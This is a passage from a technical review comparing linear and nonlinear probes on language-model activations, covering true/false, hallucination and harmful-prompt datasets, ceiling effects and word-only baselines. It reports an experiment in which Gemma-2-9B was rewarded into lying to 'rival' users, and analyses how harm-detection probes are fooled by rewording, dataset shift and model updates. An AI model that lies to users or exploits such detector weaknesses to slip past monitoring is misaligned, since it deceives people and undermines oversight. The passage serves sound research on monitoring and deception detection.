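Linearly readable XORs also create a problem for narrow datasets. If b is always 0 in the training data, a and a XOR b are identical, and a linear probe will generally put weight on both. When b changes to 1, the contribution from a XOR b reverses. If both signals are equally strong, they cancel and accuracy falls to 50%. Probes usually transfer better than that, perhaps because the XOR signals are weaker. In Llama-2-13B, the two original features lay along directions with some of the largest variance,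 while their XOR appeared only along directions with less variance.

### Two labels that coincide in the training data

A narrow dataset may also leave it unclear which concept a probe has learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* studies this problem, which it calls perfect aliasing, in a simple game. The prompt states a secret bit (0 or 1), and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model is supposed to tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite, so the answer it should give is the XOR of the bit and the user's role.

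On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. A truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe trained on these trials therefore receive identical labels and end up as the same probe. On rival trials, the two labels are always opposite. Every pair that the probe ranks correctly for one label is wrong for the other, so:

AUROC for truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

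In the paper's main experiment, Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game until it lied on every rival trial tested. At the final layer, the probe trained on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials across three training runs. A linear probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000, so the true bit was still linearly readable, and the low AUROC does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

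The labels are identical on ally trials, so a linear probe and an MLP trained only on those trials could both be perfect on new ally trials without showing which label they had learned. The experiments used only linear probes, but switching to MLPs would not remove this ambiguity. The labels also don't determine how a probe will behave on other trials. In two other models, which had learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, the ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth on rival trials.

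The probe trained on both roles had about twice as many examples, so the improvement may not come entirely from separating the labels. And because the bit appears in the prompt, the probe may be decoding a copy of the input.

To address the second limit, Jayabahu tested a version where the model had to compute the bit. The prompt gave the lengths of two queues and a rule such as "the bit is 1 if P is holding fewer than Q". The bit was an XOR of which queue was longer and the direction of the rule. In Gemma-2-9B, the linear probe trained on both roles stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in deeper layers. A linear probe can thus fail to read an interaction at one layer but read the same interaction easily at another. An MLP might have recovered the bit earlier from its two components, which would make the layers before the jump particularly informative for comparing the probes.

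### Many weak cues can fill the ceiling

A linear probe can also succeed without using the concept's encoding at all. Harmful and harmless texts may differ in topic, length, tone and vocabulary, and each difference can add a small linear signal to the activations that the probe can use.

Suppose there are 50 such cues. Each follows a bell curve in both classes, with the averages half a standard deviation apart, and within each class the cues are independent. One cue alone gives an accuracy of about 60%. If a linear probe adds up all 50, the averages of the two sums differ by 50 × 0.5 = 25. The standard deviation of each sum is √50, or about 7.1, because the variances add. The combined separation is therefore:

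d′ = 25 / √50 ≈ 3.54

With equal numbers in both classes, the best cut-off is halfway between the averages and gives an accuracy of Φ(d′/2), or about 96%. The AUROC is 0.994. The probe reaches these scores whether the model encodes harm as a direction, a magnitude or an XOR, and even if the model has no representation of harm.

Now suppose the model also has a nonlinear code for harm that only the MLP can read, and that this gives the MLP one more independent signal with a separation of 1. Without the other cues, the MLP would reach 69% accuracy and the linear probe 50%. With the 50 cues, the MLP would reach 96.7% and the linear probe 96.1%. The cues shrink the gap from 19 percentage points to about half a point, even though the model encodes harm the same way in both cases.

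Real cues are rarely independent. If every pair of cues had a correlation of 0.1 within each class, adding up all 50 would give only 77% accuracy, because much of the evidence would be redundant. Many weak cues therefore do not always produce a ceiling, though a few strong ones can.

### Why perfect training accuracy means so little

A linear probe can score perfectly on its training data even when the labels are random. For example, a common dataset of true and false claims about cities has about 1,500 statements, and a model's activations might have 4,096 coordinates. The probe fits the labels if its weights give each positive item a score of +1 and each negative item a score of −1. Finding such weights means solving about 1,500 linear equations with 4,096 unknowns. If the activations are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, these equations have a solution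 for any set of labels.

Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 what happens with larger numbers of points. Prüser, Kondor and Engel (2021), in *Aspects of a phase transition in high-dimensional random geometry*, present his result for boundaries through the origin. For T points in N dimensions, the number of ways to divide the points into two labelled classes with a flat boundary is:

C(T, N) = 2 · Σ (T − 1 choose i), summed over i from 0 to N − 1

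Dividing the number of separable labellings by 2^T, the total number of possible labellings, gives the probability that a random labelling is separable. For three points in two dimensions, the formula gives 6 of the 8 labellings, or 75%. The probability is 1 whenever T is no larger than N, and exactly one half when T = 2N. In high dimensions, it drops sharply around T = 2N. With 4,096 dimensions, random labels are therefore certain to be separable for 1,500 statements, and are separable about half the time for 8,192.

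Cover's formula assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that every set of N or fewer points is linearly independent. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, point out that this assumption usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures. They extend the theory to such data and show that the crucial number is then the dimension of the smallest flat subspace through the origin that contains the data. If the data consist of several distinct parts, each part has its own such subspace, and the crucial number is the smallest of their dimensions. If all 1,500 activations lay in a 200-dimensional subspace, for example, the halfway point would be at about 400 items. A flat boundary could almost never separate 1,500 random labels, so perfect training accuracy would be good evidence that the labels were related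 to the activations.

A dataset can have few degrees of freedom and still spread across many dimensions, as a long curve does when it keeps turning in new directions. Researchers can check whether a probe can fit random labels on their data by shuffling the training labels and refitting it with the same settings. If it still reaches 100% training accuracy, the original 100% is no evidence that the activations encode the concept, let alone that they encode it linearly. A held-out test set removes this problem, but if it comes from the same narrow dataset, it has the same missing groups and helpful cues.

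## Why true/false and hallucination datasets are easy

Many of the public datasets that researchers use to compare truth probes are narrow in ways similar to the invented examples in the previous section, largely on purpose. Their makers wanted to find out whether language models track truth at all. Short statements with undisputed labels suit that aim, but they are much less suitable for comparing linear and nonlinear probes.

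### Statements made from tables and templates

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) built the True-False set for *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, and several later studies reused it. It has 6,084 statements about cities (1,458), companies (1,200), animals (1,008), chemical elements (930), inventions (876) and scientific facts (612).

For every topic except scientific facts, Azaria and Mitchell started from a table of properties, such as each element's atomic number and symbol. They made true statements by pairing an element with one of its own properties ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and false ones by taking the value from another row, chosen at random ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). For the scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each. Two people checked the results, and Azaria and Mitchell dropped the 48 facts that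 either checker questioned.

Marks and Tegmark controlled the wording more tightly. Their main datasets each use one template:

| Dataset | Sample statement | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | "The city of Baghdad is in China." (false) | about 1,500 |
| Translations | "The Spanish word 'imaginar' means 'to imagine'." (true) | 354 |
| Comparisons with "larger" | "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four." (false) | 1,980 |
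| Comparisons with "smaller" | the same template with "smaller" | 1,980 |
| Conjunctions | two city statements joined by "and" | 1,500 |

They also wrote negated versions of the city and translation statements. They used each country as often in the false city statements as in the true ones, so that a probe could not succeed by learning that statements ending in "China" are usually true.

Both teams had good reasons for keeping the statements simple. If a probe fails on an obscure or ambiguous claim, the model may not know the answer, in which case the failure isn't evidence about how the model represents truth. Marks and Tegmark therefore used only statements that their models were very likely to understand. Azaria and Mitchell also wanted separate topics, so that they could train a probe on five and test it on the sixth.

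### What simple statements leave out

Ordinary text contains many claims that are doubtful, partly true or true only in some sense, and dataset makers tend to remove them. For the translation set, one author, a Spanish speaker, deleted words with more than one acceptable translation. Marks and Tegmark also tested their probes on CommonClaim, a less tidy collection of GPT-3 statements that people had labelled true, false or neither. They kept only the statements that all the labellers agreed were true or all agreed were false. Aiersilan similarly used FEVER, a set of claims checked against Wikipedia, but left out claims with insufficient evidence.

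These datasets therefore resemble the severity example, where a single cut was enough because only the extremes were present. A model might represent unsupported claims off to one side, away from both the true and the false ones, but these datasets contain no items that would show this.

Uniform wording makes these datasets even easier for a linear probe. Statements from one template differ in little besides the subject, the property and whether the two match, so the probe has few irrelevant differences to ignore. When Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations of the two larger Llama-2 models along the two directions of greatest variance, true and false statements visibly separated, even though the method for finding those directions uses no labels.

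The comparison statements use only numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine. Marks and Tegmark had found that LLaMA-13B represents numbers with uneven spacing, with a much larger gap between one and ten than between fifty and sixty, which would have dominated their plots. The restriction removed this known irregularity from the data, though a linear probe might still have worked with small numbers included, since larger numbers could still lie further along the same axis.

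True affirmative statements also tend to be more plausible. A statement's truth correlated with its log probability under Llama-2-70B at 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for translations. A probe could score well by detecting plausible text, and an MLP could do so just as well as a linear probe.

Marks and Tegmark guarded against this by including negated statements, where the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89. Probes they trained to recognise probable text did worse than chance on such datasets, which is good evidence that the models linearly represent something about truth beyond plausibility. A comparison that uses only affirmative statements lacks this safeguard. As Marks and Tegmark acknowledge, simple and uncontroversial statements can't separate "true" from "commonly believed", even when negated statements are included.

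### Harder false statements

In 2023, accuracy on the True-False dataset was still below the ceiling. Azaria and Mitchell's probe, an MLP with three hidden layers, averaged between 71% and 83% accuracy on topics it had not seen in training, depending on the language model. Their baselines did not include a linear probe, so the results do not compare linear and nonlinear probes. Most of the comparisons below test on a random share of the same topic, which is much easier than testing on an unseen one.

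Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, objected that many of the false statements are absurd, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". They also pointed out that some properties have very few possible values. For instance, an element's standard state can only be solid, liquid or gas.

They built a harder version by choosing wrong values that the tested model treated as plausible and keeping only facts it seemed to have learned. With the same kind of MLP on layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, average accuracy over the five table-based topics fell from 0.83 on the original statements to 0.77 on the harder ones. For animals it fell from 0.79 to 0.63, though the harder set has only 116 animal statements, so that figure is rough. The harder set also gave the probes less training data, but this doesn't explain the drop, because probes trained on the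 original statements scored slightly lower still on the harder ones, at 0.74.

In another experiment, Servedio and colleagues had Llama-2-7B and OPT-6.7B answer quiz questions from TriviaQA. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept the questions that the model got right about half the time. Average probe accuracy stayed below 0.60 at every layer they tested.

By the simple bound, a score of 0.60 leaves 0.40 of headroom, but the usable headroom may be far smaller. A model that answers a question correctly half the time may contain only weak information about which of its answers are right. The labels also came from GPT-4o mini, and any labeling mistakes would lower the best attainable score. So replacing an easy dataset with a very hard one can replace a ceiling effect with a floor effect, where all the probes score too low to tell apart.

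### Parity at the ceiling

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest case of saturation. The team trained probes on layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 70% of a set of statements about animal classes, such as "The salmon is a fish". Logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, a probe based on the difference between class averages and an MLP all reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the remaining 30%. When the model's weights were replaced with random ones, the same probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58. This contrast supports the team's conclusion that the signal comes from what the model learned in training, but it doesn't help decide whether the signal is linear, because the MLP had no room to improve on the linear probes.

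Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, compared the same four kinds of probe on statements about politics, science, borders, films and legislation. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine were the most accurate, and the MLP scored lower. The paper gives the scores only in a chart. The MLP's lower score suggests a problem with its training and is not evidence for a linear encoding.

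The table lists these results with those of Aiersilan and of Lee and colleagues, whose mean-shift study appeared in the first section. For each of those two studies, the ranges cover its three language models. The last column shows the most any MLP could have gained, assuming perfect labels.

| Study | Dataset | Linear | MLP | Items | Headroom at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues | animal classes | 1.0 | 1.0 | not stated | about 0 |
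| Aiersilan | HaluEval-QA | 0.997–0.998 | 0.998 | 400 | 0.002–0.003 |
| Aiersilan | synthetic facts | 0.998–1.00 | 0.999–1.00 | 400 | 0–0.002 |
| Aiersilan | FEVER | 0.921–0.960 | 0.927–0.959 | 400 | 0.040–0.079 |
| Aiersilan | TruthfulQA | 0.904–0.915 | 0.908–0.925 | 400 | 0.085–0.096 |
| Lee and colleagues | TruthfulQA | 0.937–0.943 | 0.938–0.944 | 4,135 | 0.057–0.063 |
| Lee and colleagues | HaluEval-Dialogue | 0.960–0.963 | 0.959–0.962 | 20,000 | 0.037–0.040 |
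| Lee and colleagues | FaithDial | 0.951–0.957 | 0.950–0.955 | 5,848 | 0.043–0.049 |
| Adarsh and colleagues | eight sets | chart only | lower than linear | 500–1,736 each | unknown |

In the first three rows, linear and nonlinear probes perform about equally well, with both scoring near the maximum. HaluEval-QA gives the model a background passage, a question and either a correct or a hallucinated answer.

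The synthetic set may also contain duplicates. Aiersilan generated it from 30 capitals, 20 chemical symbols, 20 literary works and 8 planets, with one true and one false item per fact. That makes 156 items, but the paper reports 400. If the extra items are repeats, a random split would put copies of the same statement in the training and test sets, and both probes could score perfectly by memorising them.

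Aiersilan's probes scored further below the ceiling on FEVER and TruthfulQA, but still about the same as each other. The MLP's largest gain was 0.006 on FEVER and 0.010 on TruthfulQA. These gaps are hard to interpret because each dataset has only 80 test items. If half the items are truthful, there are 1,600 pairs of truthful and hallucinated answers to rank, so a single truthful answer that moves past 16 hallucinated ones is enough to produce a gap of 0.010. Aiersilan also reported each probe at its best-scoring layer out of about 30, which tends to inflate both scores and reduce the apparent headroom.

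Bao and colleagues found another kind of parity between probes when they trained them on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, the differences between probes were negligible, although on Llama-3.1-8B the probes still failed on two of the six topics. These failures left room for improvement, but the MLP had little chance of achieving it because it had seen no negations in training and so could not have learned how negation interacts with the rest of the statement.

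### The stronger case for parity

The comparison by Lee and colleagues deserves more weight than the others because it uses between 4,135 and 20,000 items per dataset and, through five-fold cross-validation, tests on each item once. Logistic regression and an MLP with 256 hidden units both averaged an AUROC of 0.952 over nine combinations of model and dataset. If the MLP had made a fifth fewer ranking errors than logistic regression, its average would have been about 0.01 higher, but its largest gain in any combination was 0.001. It made roughly 98% to 105% as many ranking errors as logistic regression.

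A ceiling effect can't easily explain this result, unless most of the remaining errors come from wrong labels. The result is good evidence that, for these datasets and layers, an ordinary MLP extracts almost no information that logistic regression doesn't.

The restriction to "these layers" matters because Lee and colleagues compared the probes at the layer where logistic regression scored highest, which was between layers 12 and 18. This comparison would miss any advantage an MLP has in earlier layers, such as those before the jump in the queue experiment.

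The result also depends on how the researchers trained each probe. On instruction-tuned models, Lee and colleagues varied the penalty on large weights in logistic regression:

| Probe at its best layer | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, weak penalty | 0.935 |
| MLP | 0.950 |
| Logistic regression, strong penalty | 0.957 |

The MLP won by 0.015 with the weak penalty but lost by 0.007 with the strong one, so someone who tried only the weak penalty might have inferred a nonlinear signal. Scores also varied between MLPs. On the original models, the 256-unit MLP averaged 0.952, while a second one modelled on Azaria and Mitchell's design averaged 0.919. A better-trained MLP might exceed 0.952.

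Lee and colleagues limit their claim to paired examples with ready-made answers. They cite work from 2025 in which MLPs beat linear probes at detecting hallucinations token by token in free-form text, and attribute the difference to the setting. Their own pilot supports this limit, because the direction from paired examples failed on answers the model had written.

### Cues in ready-made wrong answers

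The true and false statements in a template dataset share almost all their wording, but paired answers can differ in many ways besides truth. The wrong answers in TruthfulQA imitate plausible human errors, and those in HaluEval-QA come from a language model. These wrong answers may be longer, more specific or more confident in tone than the correct ones. Together, such differences can produce a near-perfect linear score, as the 50 weak cues did in the previous section.

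HaluEval-QA seems to contain some strong cue to which answers are hallucinated. Aiersilan measured how widely the last token of each answer spreads its attention over the earlier tokens in the model's first layer. This measure alone, without a trained probe, separated correct from hallucinated answers with an AUROC between 0.866 and 0.941.

He suggests that attention concentrates on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. But attention can also spread more widely because there are more tokens, so a difference in length could produce part of the effect. Whatever the cause, a simple measurement from the first layer already ranks most pairs correctly, so it is unsurprising that a linear probe is nearly perfect a dozen layers later.

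Lee and colleagues tested whether answer length could explain the probe's scores by ranking answers by word count. This gave an AUROC of 0.546 on TruthfulQA, 0.610 on HaluEval-Dialogue and 0.511 on FaithDial. When they removed the effect of length statistically, the probe's score changed by no more than 0.003. Length alone therefore can't explain scores around 0.95, at least if one class tends to be longer than the other.

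The check would miss a length difference that runs in both directions. If every correct answer had about ten words, and the wrong ones had either four or twenty in equal numbers, length would identify the wrong answers perfectly but still have an AUROC of 0.5. A linear probe misses harm encoded as a magnitude for the same reason. Removing a linear effect of length would not correct for this pattern either.

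Length is only one cue among many. In the bell-curve model, an AUROC of 0.61 corresponds to a separation of about 0.4 standard deviations. Removing one independent cue of that strength from a probe that scores 0.960 would lower its score to about 0.958. Correcting for length should therefore barely change the score, even if the probe relied entirely on style. About 40 independent cues of that strength would be enough to reach 0.96, and a word-only baseline would test for many of them at once.

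Lee and colleagues offer further arguments that the signal is genuine, but most of them don't separate truth from style:

- **Shuffled labels:** Probes trained on random labels scored at chance. This rules out overfitting, but a real difference in style would also disappear when the labels are shuffled.
- **Agreement between models:** The pattern appears in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. All three read the same answers, so they would also pick up the same differences in style.
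- **Agreement within a dataset:** The direction from factual to hallucinated answers was similar in two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories (average cosine similarity 0.85, where 1 means identical) but nearly perpendicular between datasets (0.12). Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that each dataset contains its own type of hallucination. The two halves also share one way of producing wrong answers, so a dataset-specific style would give the same result.

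Lee and colleagues' best argument is an intervention on Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the direction from the model's activations improved its truthfulness score on TruthfulQA, and strengthening the direction made the score worse. This suggests that the direction affects the model's choices. However, the score is based on the benchmark's ready-made answers, so a direction that represents the style of those answers could have affected it too. Lee and colleagues concede that they can't definitively rule out such confounds without testing on free-form answers.

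## Why harmful-prompt datasets are easy

Harmful-prompt datasets are easy because the harmful and harmless prompts usually come from different collections and differ in so many ways that a classifier can separate them without representing harm. True/false datasets, by contrast, are easy partly because their statements are so alike.

### Two classes from two sources

Collections such as AdvBench and HarmBench were built to test whether language models refuse dangerous requests, so they contain only harmful prompts. Researchers who want to train a detector have to get harmless prompts elsewhere, often from Alpaca or Dolly, two collections of everyday instructions for training chatbots. The detector then has to separate requests for help with bombs, fraud or hacking from requests for things like tips for staying healthy.

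Topic alone is almost enough to predict the label, because few everyday instructions concern weapons or malware. Phrasing also helps, since AdvBench prompts, for example, are mostly commands, while ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions. A classifier could even score 100% by recognising only the source of each prompt, and sources differ in length, punctuation and spelling because a single team or language model often wrote most of each one.

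In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined how much detectors rely on such cues. They took at most 500 prompts from each of seven harmful and four harmless collections. For each pair of harmful and harmless collections, they trained a support vector machine on the last layer's activation at the prompt's last token and tested it on a held-out 20%. Accuracy was consistently above 98% on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models.

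### Word-only baselines

A word-only baseline is a classifier that receives the words of the prompt and none of the model's activations. Wang and colleagues used naive Bayes, which compares how common each word is in the two classes of training prompts. If the classes are equally large:

log odds of harm = Σ n(word) · log[ P(word | harmful) / P(word | harmless) ]

Here n(word) is how often the word occurs in the prompt, and P(word | harmful) is its share of all words in the harmful training prompts. Suppose "bomb" is 20 times as common in harmful prompts as in harmless ones, and "recipe" is five times as common in harmless prompts as in harmful ones. If a prompt contains each word once and its other words are neutral, the classifier computes odds of 20/5, or 4 to 1, that the prompt is harmful. It would therefore flag a request for a bath bomb recipe.

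This method's accuracy was between 0.84 and 1.00 on the same splits as the probes, and above 0.95 for most pairings. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports similar results for logistic regression on words and word pairs, with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for detecting toxicity and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

A linear probe can easily imitate a classifier of this kind. Suppose it reads the average of the prompt's token embeddings, the vectors that enter the model's first layer. Treat each of the T tokens as a word with embedding e(word), and call the average h and the probe's weights w. Then:

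w·h = (1/T) · Σ n(word) · (w·e(word))

The probe adds up a fixed score for every word, as naive Bayes does. If no embedding in the dataset's vocabulary is a weighted sum of the others, some choice of w gives every word its naive Bayes score. Dividing by T doesn't change the sign of the total, so with a cut-off at zero the probe and naive Bayes make the same decisions.

Probes used in practice read deeper layers, but each layer adds to the previous activation instead of replacing it, so much of the information about words can survive. Wang and colleagues found that probes on the first layer of three models were already 94.2% to 97.9% accurate, compared with about 99.5% at the last layer.

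For such cases, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) proposes treating a probe's accuracy as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it exceeds both the word-only baseline and the score from always guessing the more common class.

This is a good rule for deciding what to report, but a small margin over the baseline doesn't prove that the probe relies on words. When the word-only baseline scores near the ceiling, even a probe that detects harm itself can beat it only slightly.

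Even a large margin over a word-only baseline doesn't prove that the probe detects harm. Naive Bayes has no information about a word missing from its training data, whereas a language model's activations may place "grenade" close to "bomb". The probe could then recognise weapons as a topic from fewer examples. A baseline trained on little data therefore makes a probe look better than it should. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the word-only AUROC for toxicity was 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000.

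The same problem arises with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that a classifier using only word counts reached AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.91 on two sets of Gemma's responses, 0.01 to 0.03 below the probes. For Llama, the probes led by 0.03 to 0.08, which the paper interprets as information in the activations beyond what the text contains. But the model computes its activations from text, so the extra information must come from something the word counts miss, such as word order or the user's question.

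### Harmless requests in harmful-sounding sentences

Wang and colleagues tested which cues the probes used by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with harmless words while keeping its grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They trained probes on the original harmful prompts and a harmless collection, then ran them on the cleaned prompts, which should be classified as harmless.

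GPT-4o also paraphrased some of the cleaned prompts, changing the sentence pattern but not the meaning. The table gives the accuracies with Alpaca as the harmless class. Each range covers Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B.

| Harmful collection | Original test data | Cleaned prompts | Cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 99.0–99.5% | 20.6–26.4% | 82.7–99.8% |
| HarmBench | 98.6–99.5% | 21.0–36.5% | 90.5–100% |
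| MaliciousInstruct | 99.6–100% | 11.0–22.0% | not reported |
| JailbreakBench | 98.6% | 8.0–9.0% | not reported |

With Dolly as the harmless class, the detectors' accuracy on the cleaned prompts was between 13.5% and 37.0%. Across all 24 combinations, the detectors still called 63% to 92% of the cleaned prompts harmful. These low accuracies and the recovery after paraphrasing don't fit one of the paper's captions, which describes the detectors as maintaining high accuracy on cleaned prompts.

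The recovery is good evidence that sentence patterns strongly affect these detectors. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts as another control would strengthen it. If the detectors classified the paraphrases as harmless too, phrasing would explain nearly all of their behavior, whereas a harmful classification would mean that content matters as well. GPT-4o's rewording may also have made the prompts more like Alpaca's, which an earlier OpenAI model generated.

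Memorisation may also be part of the explanation. The HarmBench percentages for cleaned prompts are all multiples of 0.5, which fits a set of 200 prompts but not the 40 or so in a 20% test split. Most of the cleaned prompts were therefore probably near-copies of training prompts labelled "harmful".

Individual words also affected the results. The detectors flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in the XSTest benchmark, which include questions with alarming words. In *The Illusion of Intent*, removing highly predictive words lowered the AUROC of probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10. Because that is far below the chance level of 0.5, the altered prompts must have contained other cues that misled the probes.

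Detectors that rely on patterns specific to their training collections should fail on other collections, and Wang and colleagues found that they did. After training on Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions, detectors for seven models caught between 0% and 7.5% of HarmBench prompts and between 0.4% and 15.2% of AdvBench prompts. Grammar may be one reason, since HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of commands, like the harmless prompts in Alpaca. The word-only classifier might have failed too, but Wang and colleagues report its accuracy only on test prompts from the training collections.

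The language models themselves did much better when asked whether a prompt was harmful, with accuracies of 96.5% to 100%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harm and that the probes fail to use this understanding. They may well be right, but they tested the models on original prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench, which are easy to separate by their words. Asking about the cleaned prompts would have been a better test.

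### Prompts that defeat keywords

XSTest is harder than the usual pairings because alarming words appear in both classes. It contrasts 250 harmless prompts, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", with 200 harmful ones, such as "How can I kill a person?".

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained logistic regression probes on XSTest in four base models, which have not yet been trained as chatbots. The study mainly tested whether the probes would still work on models later trained from these, including ones distilled from a stronger reasoning model, and they largely did. It also carefully compares the probes with text-only classifiers.

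Tsatsos divided XSTest into eight groups of related prompts and always tested on a group left out of training. The best text-only classifier used sequences of three to five characters and had an AUROC of 0.728. Single words gave 0.679, and prompt length gave 0.508.

A second test used 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful, all from OR-Bench, a benchmark for unnecessary refusals. Tsatsos had trained the probes and the text-only classifier on XSTest and did not retrain them for this test. The text-only classifier scored 0.640.

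| Base model | XSTest AUROC | Lead over text | OR-Bench AUROC | Lead over text | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.15 | 0.747 | 0.11 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.18 | 0.669 | 0.03 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.17 | 0.702 | 0.06 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.20 | 0.840 | 0.20 | 29% |

On XSTest, the probes outperformed the text-only classifiers, clearly using information that the classifiers missed. On OR-Bench, Llama's probe lost more than four fifths of that advantage and Qwen2.5-14B's lost almost two thirds, while the largest model's probe kept all of it. The text-only classifiers had at most 450 training prompts, so better-trained classifiers might have narrowed the gap on both datasets.

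The last column shows how often the probes flagged harmless prompts that look harmful. The probes flagged a prompt if they gave it at least a 50% probability of being unsafe. Tsatsos did not tune this cut-off, and a higher one would have produced fewer false alarms. But the same cut-off flagged at most 3% of 500 Alpaca instructions, so the probes reacted specifically to alarming content. They also missed 19% to 41% of the toxic prompts.

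When Tsatsos kept the toxic OR-Bench prompts and replaced the alarming but harmless ones with Alpaca instructions, every probe had an AUROC between 0.944 and 0.998. An MLP could therefore have gained at most 0.056. With OR-Bench's own harmless prompts, the largest possible gains over the base-model probes were between 0.160 and 0.331, although errors in the benchmark's moderation labels would reduce them. Tsatsos trained only linear probes, so it is unknown whether an MLP would have achieved any of these larger gains.

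### Many tokens from very few prompts

A near-perfect score can also come from very little data. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams and weapons. Each probe had just 10 harmful prompts and 10 Alpaca prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average AUROC was about 0.97 for probes on the output of the attention step and about 0.88 for probes on the running activation after each layer.

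Shah and colleagues used the activation from every token as a separate example, so 20 prompts of 15 tokens each would provide 300 activations but only 20 independent examples. They used 80% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, but don't specify whether all the tokens of a prompt stayed in the same set. If the tokens stayed together, each probe's test set came from only two prompts. If they were split up, nearly every test token came from a prompt that also supplied training tokens, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt.

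The probes did much worse on new data. Shah and colleagues combined them by taking the highest of the 55 scores, then tested the combined probe on 100 HarmBench prompts and 100 school mathematics problems. These two sets have hardly any topics in common, yet accuracy averaged 0.65 across layers, where guessing would give 0.50. The words that scored highest for "weapon" included "terrorism", but also "the" and "Halifax".

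Such small datasets also make it difficult to infer anything about geometry. Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new linear probe on what remained. The new probes still had an average AUROC of about 0.96, which they suggest may indicate a nonlinear representation. But with a few hundred activations in 4,096 dimensions, many directions can separate the classes, so it is unsurprising that a second linear probe succeeds.

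They also found that the 55 probes' weights mostly shared one direction, and concluded that harm occupies a nearly one-dimensional space. If all 55 probes used the same 10 Alpaca prompts, as the description suggests, a direction that only distinguishes those prompts from other text could produce the same result.

The steering experiments provide better evidence that the shared direction is related to harm. Steering Llama along it cut the success rate of an automated jailbreak attack from 94% to 50%. In Qwen2-7B, the attack succeeded every time with or without steering. The Llama result shows only that the direction influences the model's behaviour, and a model with a curved encoding of harm could respond the same way.

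### Linear and nonlinear probes on these datasets

Wang and colleagues also compared types of classifier on Gemma-3-4B. Logistic regression, the support vector machine and an MLP with 100 hidden units all reached 99.0% accuracy on ordinary test data, so the MLP could have beaten the other two by at most one percentage point. Their 500-prompt limit and 20% split imply about 200 test prompts, which means each classifier made about two errors.

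All three classifiers fell to between 23% and 30% on the cleaned prompts. After paraphrasing, the MLP reached 90.2% and the support vector machine 82.7%. This gap is not good evidence of a nonlinear encoding of harm, because all the paraphrased prompts are harmless, so a classifier that flagged unfamiliar text less often would also have scored higher. The paper groups the support vector machine with linear methods but doesn't state its kernel, which determines whether its boundary is flat or curved.

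When a classifier can reach the ceiling from a prompt's words alone, as it did with the 50 weak cues in the earlier example, a linear probe and an MLP can both reach it without using any representation of harm. Equal scores on these datasets therefore provide no specific evidence about how the model encodes harm.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested an MLP as part of a study of how model updates affect probes. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set a cut-off that flagged 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the underlying language model with an updated version, without changing the probe or its cut-off. In one update of Mistral-7B, the linear probe's false-positive rate rose from 1% to 15%, although its AUROC fell by only 0.006.

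They repeated the experiment with an MLP in nine combinations of update and dataset. After the update, the MLP's false-positive rate at least doubled in seven of them, compared with eight for the linear probe, and its AUROC never changed by more than 0.0079. That small change doesn't show how large the gap is between the MLP and the linear probe, because an MLP could be equally stable with an AUROC of 0.90 or 0.96.

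Before the updates, the linear probes had AUROCs of 0.909 to 0.920 on Aegis 2.0, one of the two safety datasets (the other was WildGuardMix), so an MLP could have scored at most 0.09 higher. Shire and Kim report only the change in the MLP's AUROC, not the AUROC itself, so their results don't show whether it outperformed the linear probes.

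## What comparisons find when both probes still make errors

When linear probes still make errors, nonlinear probes often correct some of them. The gains are mostly small and depend heavily on whether the test data resemble the training data. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison. It tests linear, MLP and polynomial probes on four language models, training them to detect harmful prompts in WildGuardMix. This safety dataset has about 86,800 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, many of them adversarial. The probes use each prompt's activations averaged over its tokens, and the scores are averages over five training runs.

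### The polynomial probe

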